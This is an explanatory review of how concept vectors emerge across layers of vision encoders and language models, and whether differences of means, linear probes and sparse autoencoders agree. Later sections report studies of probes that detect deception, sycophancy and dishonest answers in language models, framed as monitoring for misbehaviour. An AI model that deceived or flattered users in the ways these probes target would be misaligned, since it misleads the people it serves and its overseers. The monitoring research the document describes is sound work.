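# How concept representations emerge across the layers of vision encoders and language models, and whether mean differences, linear probes and sparse autoencoders agree about them

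## What does it mean for a concept to emerge at a layer?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One popular approach takes a human concept, such as "dog" or "negation", and looks for a concept vector, which is a direction in the space of possible activations along which inputs with the concept differ from inputs without it. Researchers have three common ways of finding concept vectors, each of which works at any layer. They have used them in language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and in vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers that other programs can use.

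Nothing guarantees that the three ways give the same vector, or that the vector at layer 3 resembles the one at layer 30.

### What a layer holds

Most models in this literature are transformers. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, or embedding, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a series of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position on its own. Each part adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the stream at a given position is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there. At the end, the model converts the stream into scores for the next token.

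Because of this additive design, the stream has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so a direction at layer 5 can at least be compared with one at layer 20. The design also gives individual coordinates no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 300th coordinate therefore need not mean anything by itself, and a concept's direction may point anywhere, so finding it requires a method.

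Vision transformers apply the same architecture to images. The model cuts the image into square patches and maps each to a vector called a patch token. It usually adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. The class token accumulates information about the patches through attention, and a classifier can then use it to label the whole image (*Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*, 2021).

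*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of DINOv2, a vision encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled images. At each layer, the model represents an image as 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four "registers", which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch. "The activation for this photo of a dog" at a given layer could therefore mean any of 261 vectors, or an average of some of them.

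### Emergence is a matter of degree

A concept emerges over a range of layers as its separability rises. Separability is how easily a simple calculation can sort examples of the concept, such as photos of dogs, from everything else. A photo of a dog contains all the evidence that it shows a dog before the first layer processes it. Later layers compute only from what earlier ones pass on, so they can make dog photos easier to separate, but they cannot add information about the picture.

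In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measures a concept's separability in language models as the distance between the average positive and average negative activations, scaled by how spread out each group is. Across 35 models and seven concepts, separability often peaked at several layers. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, sentiment peaks at layer 10, while temporal order (which of two events came first) peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Saying that temporal order "emerges at layer 12" therefore describes only one point in a longer process.

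These results come from a single independent researcher, and the second version of the paper retracts some claims made in the first. The number of peaks also depends on the smallest bump the detector counts as a peak. Henry warns that the score is a proxy, because two layers can have the same score and still differ in how well the best possible classifier would do.

### A concept is a pair of example sets

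*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a yes-or-no label for whether each sample in a dataset has a given property. Its image labels come from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which people have drawn and named boxes around objects. A picture counts as positive for "dog" if a box with that name covers at least 1% of it, and the paper uses the 100 pictures with the largest boxes for each concept.

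The negative examples affect a concept vector as much as the positive ones do. If we compute a "dog" vector by comparing dog photos with random photos, it may mostly encode "animal" or "outdoors". If we compare dog photos with cat photos instead, those shared properties largely cancel, and the vector we would still label "dog" encodes something narrower.

This caused trouble in Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which uses pairs of sentences for 17 concepts. Human raters checked a sample of the pairs, and the supposedly neutral sentences for "moral valence" turned out to be morally bad. A vector computed from those pairs runs from bad to good, so we can learn little from it about how the model distinguishes moral matters from everything else. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because a classifier can separate good from bad perfectly well.

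Whether a concept seems to be present can depend on the choice of label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

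### Directions or regions?

To give a concept a single vector is to assume something about how networks store concepts. The linear representation hypothesis makes the assumption explicit: concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Fel and colleagues state a strict version. An activation $a$ with $n$ numbers is a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary,

$$a = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_c v_c,$$

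where the dictionary is much larger than the space ($c \gg n$), the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few of the weights $z_i$ differ from zero for any one activation. The idea that a network fits in more features than it has dimensions, at the price of slight overlaps, goes by the name of superposition.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which some arrange in a spiral. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was never among those concepts. The survey's remedy is to make each claim about one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. That seems right, and it means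 that a result for "dog" at layer 8 of one encoder does not carry over to "negation" at layer 20 of a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes concepts that a linear classifier can separate, concepts that have a consistent direction, and concepts whose vectors add to form the vectors of composite concepts. Separability is the easiest to establish, but it does not guarantee a direction that one could use to manipulate the concept.

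The main rival view holds that concepts are regions or curved surfaces. Fel and colleagues come to prefer an account in which a patch of a rabbit photo lies near a "rabbit" landmark among animals, a "brown" landmark among colours and a "fluffy" landmark among textures. In this account, having a concept means lying close to its landmark within a bounded area. Fel, Kowal and Byun offer some evidence for extended shapes in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They broke the activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, into small multidimensional blocks instead of single directions. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions, and most concepts took up two to four. I don't read this as proof, because a method that allows a concept 16 dimensions is more likely to find several in use than a method that allows only one. But the finding is plausible, since dogs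 vary in size, breed, pose and colour, and one number cannot track all of that.

If the rival view is correct, no single vector represents "dog". Mean differences, linear probes and sparse autoencoders could give three different but reasonable directions through the same region, and their disagreement would reflect the shape of the concept as much as any fault in the methods.

### Three ways to find the vector

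Suppose we want a vector for "dog". For a vision encoder, we collect photographs with and without dogs. For a language model, we collect passages about dogs and similar passages about something else.

The difference of means is the average activation on the dog examples minus the average on the others. It involves no training and is computed the same way for photographs and text.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that we train to tell the two sets of activations apart, and its weights serve as the vector. Because training rewards only correct classification, the weights may rely on any cue that happens to separate the examples, such as a snout in the photographs or the word "leash" in the text.

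A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. We search the dictionary for a latent that is active on dog photographs or passages about dogs, and use its decoder direction, which is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, as our vector.

The SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* had 32,000 latents, of which at most eight could be active on any token. Its training does not require any of them to match our word "dog". *ClasSAE* (2026) illustrates such a match, though with an SAE variant that uses class labels in training. On a photo of a Siamese cat beside an American Staffordshire terrier, some latents were active on the patches showing the terrier and others on the patches showing the cat. These latents correspond to breeds, though, which are much narrower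 categories than "dog".

### Three meanings of "convergence"

The claim that concept vectors "converge" in later layers can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Emergence can mean that two methods give similar vectors for a concept at the same layer, and that these vectors become more similar in deeper layers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The main question here is whether the methods converge in this sense.

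Emergence can also mean that a concept's direction stops changing from one layer to the next. Henry tracked the difference of means for 17 concepts in 29 language models, and compared the directions at the start and end of each range of layers over which separability rises and falls. Their average cosine was only 0.285. In seven of the models, two estimates from separate halves of the data at one layer had a cosine of about 0.970, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the change. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer of peak separability, where estimates are cleanest, and directions at the start of a range are noisier. Henry tested only the difference of means, so it is still unknown whether a probe's vector or an SAE's changes in the same way.

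Finally, "convergence" can mean that two different models arrange their concepts alike. We usually can't compute a cosine between their vectors directly, because one model may use 768 numbers per token and the other several thousand. We can instead compare the pattern of distances within each model, for instance by checking whether "dog" lies closer to "wolf" than to "teapot" in both. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) takes this idea from the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 called such a match a second-order isomorphism. Representational similarity analysis measures the match by correlating the two models' tables of distances.

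One of these claims can hold when another fails. A difference of means and a probe might match closely at every layer while both turn steadily through the network. Two models might share an arrangement of concepts under one method but not under another. Agreement between methods comes first because the vectors behind the other two claims have to be computed with some method. If the methods disagree, a finding that the direction for a concept has settled, or that two models share a geometry, partly reflects the method used.

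### What has to stay fixed

Any comparison across layers or models depends on a few choices that are easy to overlook.

In text, the first of these is token position. In the sentence "The dog slept by the door," the embedding at "dog" already identifies the word, so the concept is separable there before the first block runs. At the last position, it becomes separable only after attention has moved information about the dog there. The same model and sentence would therefore give two different depths of emergence. Henry reasonably reads the final token throughout, but his depths do not apply to a study that reads the word itself.

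For images, the corresponding choice is how to pool hundreds of tokens into a single vector. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, found that the class token and an average over patches classify images about equally well, given suitable learning rates. That result concerns the final output of models trained for each readout, so it doesn't show that the two are interchangeable elsewhere. Tang and colleagues used both kinds of token inside the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. With 100 examples per concept, the farthest example lay at an average cosine distance of 0.745 from the concept's central axis for patch tokens and 0.323 for the class token.

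Some studies change which tokens they read as they move through the layers. *Beyond Compression* (2026) follows CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, through its class token. For DINOv2, it averages the patch tokens at the middle and last layers, then uses the class token for the output. The last two DINOv2 stages therefore come from the same layer and differ only in the tokens used, so a change between them is not an effect of depth. The switch is partly excusable because DINOv2 has no single natural readout. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) notes that DINOv2's official classifier uses the class token and the patch average together. Averaging also hides differences between tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that registers and patch tokens with unusually large norms play different roles, though it tested only layer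 8 of the smallest DINOv2. It is safer to examine the class token, the individual patches and their mean separately at every layer, as *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) does.

Layer 10 is 42% of the way through Pythia-1.4B but only 21% of the way through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Researchers therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. They don't all count layers the same way, though. Henry leaves out the embedding and starts counting at the output of the first block, while Tang and colleagues list 13 layers for a CLIP encoder with 12 blocks. In a 12-block model, being off by one changes a result's relative depth by about eight percentage points.

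Relative depth also matches layers only by position, and layers at the same relative depth, such as 90%, may do quite different things in different models. Tang and colleagues found that concepts became easier to tell apart towards the last layers of several vision encoders, but harder to tell apart towards the last layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

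## When do a difference of means and a linear probe find the same direction?

A difference of means and a linear probe start from the same two sets of activations, and sometimes they give roughly the same concept vector. The angle between their vectors depends mostly on how the examples within each class scatter around their average, and we can calculate it exactly for one idealised kind of data.

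### The two calculations

Write $\mu_+$ for the average activation on the positive examples and $\mu_-$ for the average on the negative ones. The difference of means is

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Computing a difference of means only requires deciding which examples to use and how to average their tokens. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools every token of every response into one average, so a 200-token response counts ten times as much as a 20-token one.

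The usual linear probe is logistic regression. It multiplies the activation $a$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds an offset $b$, and turns the result into a probability that the concept is present:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}.$$

Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if example $i$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

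The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to correct labels. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then drop $b$ and keep $w$ as the concept vector.

A little calculus shows how $w$ relates to $d$. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero, which for the weights means

$$\alpha w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\,(1 - p_i)\,a_i ,$$

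where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained probe gives to the correct label of example $i$. The same condition for $b$ makes the shortfalls $1 - p_i$ add up to the same total in both classes. The probe's vector is therefore also a difference of two means, but of weighted means, in which each example counts in proportion to its shortfall. A dog photo with $p_i = 0.99$ gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with $p_i = 0.5$. The plain difference of means counts both photos equally.

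So the two vectors point in the same direction when all the examples are about equally hard. The same happens under heavy regularisation, because a large $\alpha$ pushes the weights towards zero. Every probability then moves towards a half (if the classes are the same size), so the weighted means become ordinary means. Under light regularisation, borderline examples contribute most to $w$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the difference of means depends only on the two class centres, while logistic regression fits its weights to all the training activations and can therefore separate the classes better.

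### How scatter within a class tilts the probe

Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies within a class and which coordinates vary together. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an activation $a$ belongs to the positive class are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu_+)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_-) + \text{constant}.$$

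When we multiply out the brackets, the terms that are quadratic in $a$ cancel, because $\Sigma$ is the same for both classes. What remains is

$$d^\top \Sigma^{-1} a + \text{constant}.$$

The log-odds of a logistic probe are $w \cdot a + b$, so the best possible probe has

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d .$$

This vector is the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under these assumptions, no score of any kind separates the two classes better.

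The probe and the difference of means point the same way when $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma^{-1}d$ is then a multiple of $d$. This happens if within-class variation is equal in all directions, or if it is uneven but $d$ lies along one of its principal axes. Otherwise the probe tilts away from $d$. The angle between them is always below 90 degrees, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is positive definite and so $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$ is positive, but it can come close to 90. If the variance along the widest direction is 100 times the variance along the narrowest, the cosine of the angle can be as low as about 0.2.

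Take a layer with only two coordinates. Dog photos average $(1, 0)$ and other photos average $(0, 0)$, so $d = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} d = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe points along $(1, -0.8)$, and its cosine with $d$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2} = 0.78$, an angle of about 39 degrees.

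The second coordinate has the same average for dogs and non-dogs, but giving it a negative weight helps because its noise is positively correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both dogs and sunlight, while the second rises only with sunlight. Subtracting some of the second coordinate would then remove some of the effect of sunlight from the first. A threshold along $d$ classifies 69% of photos correctly, compared with 80% for a threshold along the probe's direction.

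If the correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the probe points along $(1, -0.3)$ and its cosine with the difference of means rises to 0.96. The probe has little shared noise to cancel, so its accuracy is 70%, compared with 69% for the difference of means.

### Why a rising cosine can mislead

Now suppose these two cases are an early and a late layer of one network. The cosine between the two methods' directions rises from 0.78 to 0.96 only because the shape of the noise changes. $d$ is the same at both layers, and the best probe is less accurate at the later one. A rising cosine therefore doesn't show on its own that the concept has become clearer or more settled. To interpret it, we also need to know how the within-class covariance changed.

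The analyst's settings can move the cosine too. Sadeghi and Becker study a family of vectors

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding $\lambda I$ is like mixing in extra noise that is equal in all directions. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ swings round to $d$, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, it approaches the full Fisher discriminant. In the example with correlation 0.8, setting $\lambda = 1$ changes the vector to $(1, -0.4)$ and raises its cosine with $d$ from 0.78 to 0.93. The data are exactly the same.

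The cosine between the two directions also depends on the units of each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream freely, and a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, but stretching a coordinate can change them. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, $d$ becomes $(10, 0)$. The probe's first weight must shrink by the same factor to give the same scores, so the probe becomes $(0.1, -0.8)$. The cosine falls from 0.78 to 0.12, although the probe still classifies every photo as before.

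In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use simulated data to show that rescaling a coordinate can turn a linear probe's direction away from the concept. When they multiplied the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000, the probe's weight on it shrank, so small weights on other coordinates dominated the direction.

Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, so researchers must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing the weights with a difference of means in the original coordinates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion explicitly. A study that skips it compares vectors in different units,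 and the cosine between them has no clear meaning.

### Reading a concept out and writing it in

In the example, the probe put a large weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with dogs. Haufe and colleagues warned about this in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, where a classifier may give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise because that noise helps to remove noise from another sensor. They distinguished filters from patterns. A probe's weights are a filter, a vector whose dot product with an activation gives a score for the concept. A difference of means is a pattern, which describes how the data change when the concept is present.

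Pahde and colleagues carry the distinction over to concept activation vectors, as much of the vision literature calls concept vectors. A filter comes from a regression that predicts the label from the activation. For a pattern, they run the regression the other way and predict each coordinate of the activation from the label, which gives

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} .$$

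For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference of means up to a constant factor. Each coordinate's value no longer depends on the other coordinates, so a coordinate with the same average in both classes gets a value of zero, even if its noise could help a probe predict the label.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations converts it into a pattern. In the worked example, the within-class covariance times $(1, -0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which again points along $d$. Sadeghi and Becker give the general result for the Fisher discriminant, using the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. This conversion can help explain why a probe and a difference of means disagree. If the converted probe lines up with $d$, correlated noise accounts for the disagreement. Otherwise there is another cause, perhaps too few examples or classes whose covariances differ.

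Pahde and colleagues tested which vector is closer to a concept's true direction. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed single body parts on computer-generated birds. This gave them pairs of images that differed only in the concept, and they used the change in activation within a pair as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction than the probe did on all three datasets. The probe, a linear support vector machine, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. For the timestamps, the neurons with the largest weights in the difference of means responded to the timestamp, while some of those with the largest weights in the probe responded to other things.

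The experiment's measure of truth favours the pattern, because the average change over many matched pairs is by definition a difference of means. The experiment still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to how activations move when someone edits the concept into an image, but it doesn't settle whether that movement should count as the concept's direction for every purpose.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also favours the pattern. It models an activation as the sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, and defines a one-parameter family of directions that runs from the filter to the pattern and beyond. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern.

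If the dog photos show more grass than the other photos, the difference of means $d$ keeps a grass component however many such photos we add. Hiramatsu and colleagues argue that differences of means in language models routinely mix several concepts in this way. A linear probe can in principle learn to discount the grass if its training set has enough photos of dogs indoors and of lawns without dogs.

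The filter is the right vector for detecting a concept, while the pattern better describes what changes in the network when the concept appears. The pattern is also more natural to compare with an SAE's decoder direction, because both describe an addition to the activation.

### Mass-mean probes

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, introduced the mass-mean probe, a linear classifier built from the difference of means. It projects an activation onto $d$ and converts the result into a probability. The paper also proposes a version that scores an activation by $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} a$. This is the best probe from the derivation above, computed directly from the means and the covariance instead of by gradual training.

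"Mass-mean direction" usually means plain $d$, but the covariance-corrected version, which gives a different vector, also has "mass-mean" in its name. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests plain $d$, the covariance-corrected version and logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. All three separate the classes cleanly. However, the paper's plots show each method at a different layer (14, 26 and 20), so any visible difference between the directions combines the effects of method and depth.

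According to Marks and Tegmark, the plain mass-mean probe classified true and false statements less accurately than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B, but about equally well in the 13B and 70B versions. The two directions may be closer in the larger models, or true and false statements may be so easy to separate there that quite different directions all do well.

### With fewer examples than dimensions

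The Gaussian derivation assumes that we know $\Sigma$. In practice, a layer has thousands of dimensions and a concept often has only a few hundred examples, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Along some directions, training examples of the same class don't vary at all. If $d$ has any component along those directions, a probe that uses only that component gives every positive training example one score and every negative example a different one. This probe separates the training set perfectly but may do much worse on new data.

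Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the covariance correction matters in real models. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. For each model and concept, they computed $w_\lambda$ at 13 values of $\lambda$ and used each vector to score held-out texts. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The best vectors had $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance per dimension and reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

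Two vectors along the same line would rank the texts identically and have the same AUROC, so the within-class scatter in these models must be far from even. AUROC does not measure the angle between the vectors, though. These vectors also come from a formula rather than from training. When a trained logistic probe can separate the training data perfectly and $\alpha$ is close to zero, it tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the training examples nearest the gap.

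The number of training examples can also affect agreement. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compared unregularised logistic probes with differences of means for 148 object concepts in ResNet50, an image classifier. With 10 training examples, the two vectors were nearly identical. With 50, they were less similar, although their average cosine similarity was still higher than the researchers expected.

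The weighted means explain why. When there are only a few examples in a space of many thousands of dimensions, they are all about equally far apart. They are therefore about equally hard to classify, and the probe weights them almost equally. As more examples are added, some become easy to classify and lose their influence. The probes kept getting more accurate with more data, while the differences of means did not. High agreement can therefore be a sign of too little data, so comparing agreement for a layer or model probed with 10 examples to agreement for one probed with 500 would be misleading.

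Sampling noise has the opposite effect when the two vectors come from separate data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports the reliability of both methods, computed by splitting the topics in half 20 times. For English text, with activations taken at the last token, one model's difference of means had a reliability of 0.858 and its probe weights had 0.516. When activations were averaged over tokens instead, the figures were 0.724 and 0.182. In Yoruba, neither method gave a stable vector (0.105 and −0.016).

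Given these numbers, even if the two methods had exactly the same true direction, estimating one from each half of the English last-token data would give an expected cosine of about $\sqrt{0.858 \times 0.516} = 0.67$. A cosine of 0.67 would therefore not be evidence that the methods differ. The probe's low reliability may be partly due to the set-up, since the paper used one fixed regularisation strength and did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen for the probe's stability.

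A probe can detect a concept well without having a stable direction. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with very few positive examples, as might be necessary when monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour. One set of probes detected spam from one model's activations and was trained with 1,750 negative examples. Another detected dishonest answers from a second model's activations and was trained with 340. With 1 to 10 positives, the five best kinds of probe scored higher in AUROC than they did with balanced training sets, by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage nearly disappeared.

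"Reliable" in their title refers to detection. They did not compare directions, and they left mass-mean probes for later work. Extra negatives should do little for a difference of means here, because they make the estimate of $\mu_-$ more precise but leave $\mu_+$ as noisy as before. With a single positive example, $d$ contains every peculiarity of that example. A probe that accounts for covariance could benefit more, since many negatives also help it estimate which directions vary for reasons unrelated to the concept.

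### Five probes for three behaviours

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two methods on safety-related concepts. It studies deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deception inputs present the same true fact after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The high-stakes inputs are requests about situations with serious or trivial consequences. The sycophancy inputs are replies that either agree with a professor's false claim or do not.

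For each concept, they trained a mass-mean probe and a logistic probe, each in two versions, one using the last token and one averaging over tokens. A fifth probe, also logistic, learned how much weight to give each token. The table shows the AUROC of all five on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data and on a different kind of data.

| Probe | Deception: same | Deception: role-play | High stakes: same | High stakes: real chats | Sycophancy: same | Sycophancy: arithmetic |
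|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, last token | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Mass-mean, average | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, average | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

Bajwa and Poesio also plot the cosine between every pair of the five directions, at one layer for each behaviour (12, 20 and 19 of 32), and treat values well below 1 as a sign that the directions are genuinely different. However, they trained the logistic probes on standardised activations and computed the mass-mean vectors in the original coordinates, and they don't say whether they converted the probe weights back to those coordinates before taking cosines. If they didn't, part of any difference between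 the logistic and mass-mean directions comes from the standardisation.

The detection scores don't have this problem, because the researchers standardised new activations in the same way before scoring them. For the high-stakes concept, with activations averaged over tokens, the logistic probe scores 0.993 and the mass-mean probe 0.962. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of negatives, the logistic probe catches 86% of the positives and the mass-mean probe 40%, so their directions must differ. For sycophancy at the last token, the two methods score almost the same on familiar data (0.976 and 0.975) but differ on arithmetic questions (0.879 and 0.847), so matching scores on one dataset are weak evidence that two probes have found the same direction.

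The choice of tokens matters about as much as the choice of method. On real chats, both last-token probes for high stakes score 0.69, and the three that use every token score 0.74 to 0.77. For sycophancy, the last-token probes score higher, because the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final words. The comparison slightly favours mass-mean probes, since Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by the accuracy of a mass-mean probe.

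### An accurate probe may have learned something else

Even if the two vectors agreed perfectly, they might not represent the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by deliberately building faulty probes. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. Then they ran it on more horse-free images and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second probe to recognise those 50 images. Its training images contained no horses, so it could only have learned things that tend to accompany horses, such as pasture.

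Across all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes classified 81% of test images correctly, and the deliberately wrong probes classified 74% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has learned the concept itself.

The average cosine between the ordinary and the wrong probes was 0.62, which the researchers took as a sign that ordinary probes also rely heavily on accompanying features. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies. Some similarity was inevitable because the first probe selected the images for the second, and the published procedure also reuses the same negative training images for both. Shared negatives alone can produce a sizeable cosine. Two differences of means computed from pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.5 if they shared the same negatives and each used as many positives as negatives.

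A separate test avoids this difficulty and supports the researchers' conclusion. They pasted the objects from the test images onto random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the logistic probes and from 80% to 54% for the differences of means. Some of the drop may have occurred because pasted images look unnatural. But a third method, trained to match the object's outline, fell only from 63% to 59%, so the loss of the original background probably explains most of the drop in the other two.

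The two methods failed this test by nearly the same amount. Both were fitted to photographs in which horses stand in fields, and both vectors pointed partly towards fields. A difference of means and a probe may agree because of the concept or because of something else the examples have in common, and the cosine between their vectors does not distinguish these cases.

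## How does a sparse autoencoder yield a vector for a named concept?

A difference of means and a linear probe both depend on the same labelled examples, so they can make the same mistake, such as treating pasture as part of "horse". A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so it could provide an independent check on the other two. But labels are still needed to choose which of its thousands of latents represents "horse", and some ways of choosing make the check no longer independent.

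### What an SAE computes

The encoder turns an activation $a$ into $M$ latent activations $z_1, \dots, z_M$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat a$:

$$z_j = \max(0,\; u_j \cdot a + c_j), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j v_j .$$

Each latent has its own encoder weights $u_j$, offset $c_j$ and decoder direction $v_j$, while all latents share the vector $b$. The number of latents, $M$, is usually much larger than $n$, the number of coordinates in $a$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents per coordinate, or 73,728 latents for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google.

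In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most latent activations to zero, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Researchers fix the length of every $v_j$ at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving each $z_j$ and doubling each $v_j$.

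The penalty also shrinks latent activations that should be large. If an activation is 5 times one decoder direction, the loss is smallest at $z = 5 - \beta/2$ rather than at $z = 5$. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It computes $u_j \cdot a + c_j$ for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Every activation then has at most $k$ active latents, however complex the input.

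The usual reason for such a large dictionary is superposition, which would leave individual neurons responding to mixtures of unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in vision models. He also estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses he audited in a modern language model have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if it holds, researchers could often study a network's own neurons without training an SAE first.

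### Why researchers use the decoder direction

Each latent has two vectors in activation space, $u_j$ and $v_j$, and either could serve as the concept vector. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the usual reason for choosing the decoder direction $v_j$, which is that it specifies what the latent contributes, while the activation measures how much of the latent is present in an input.

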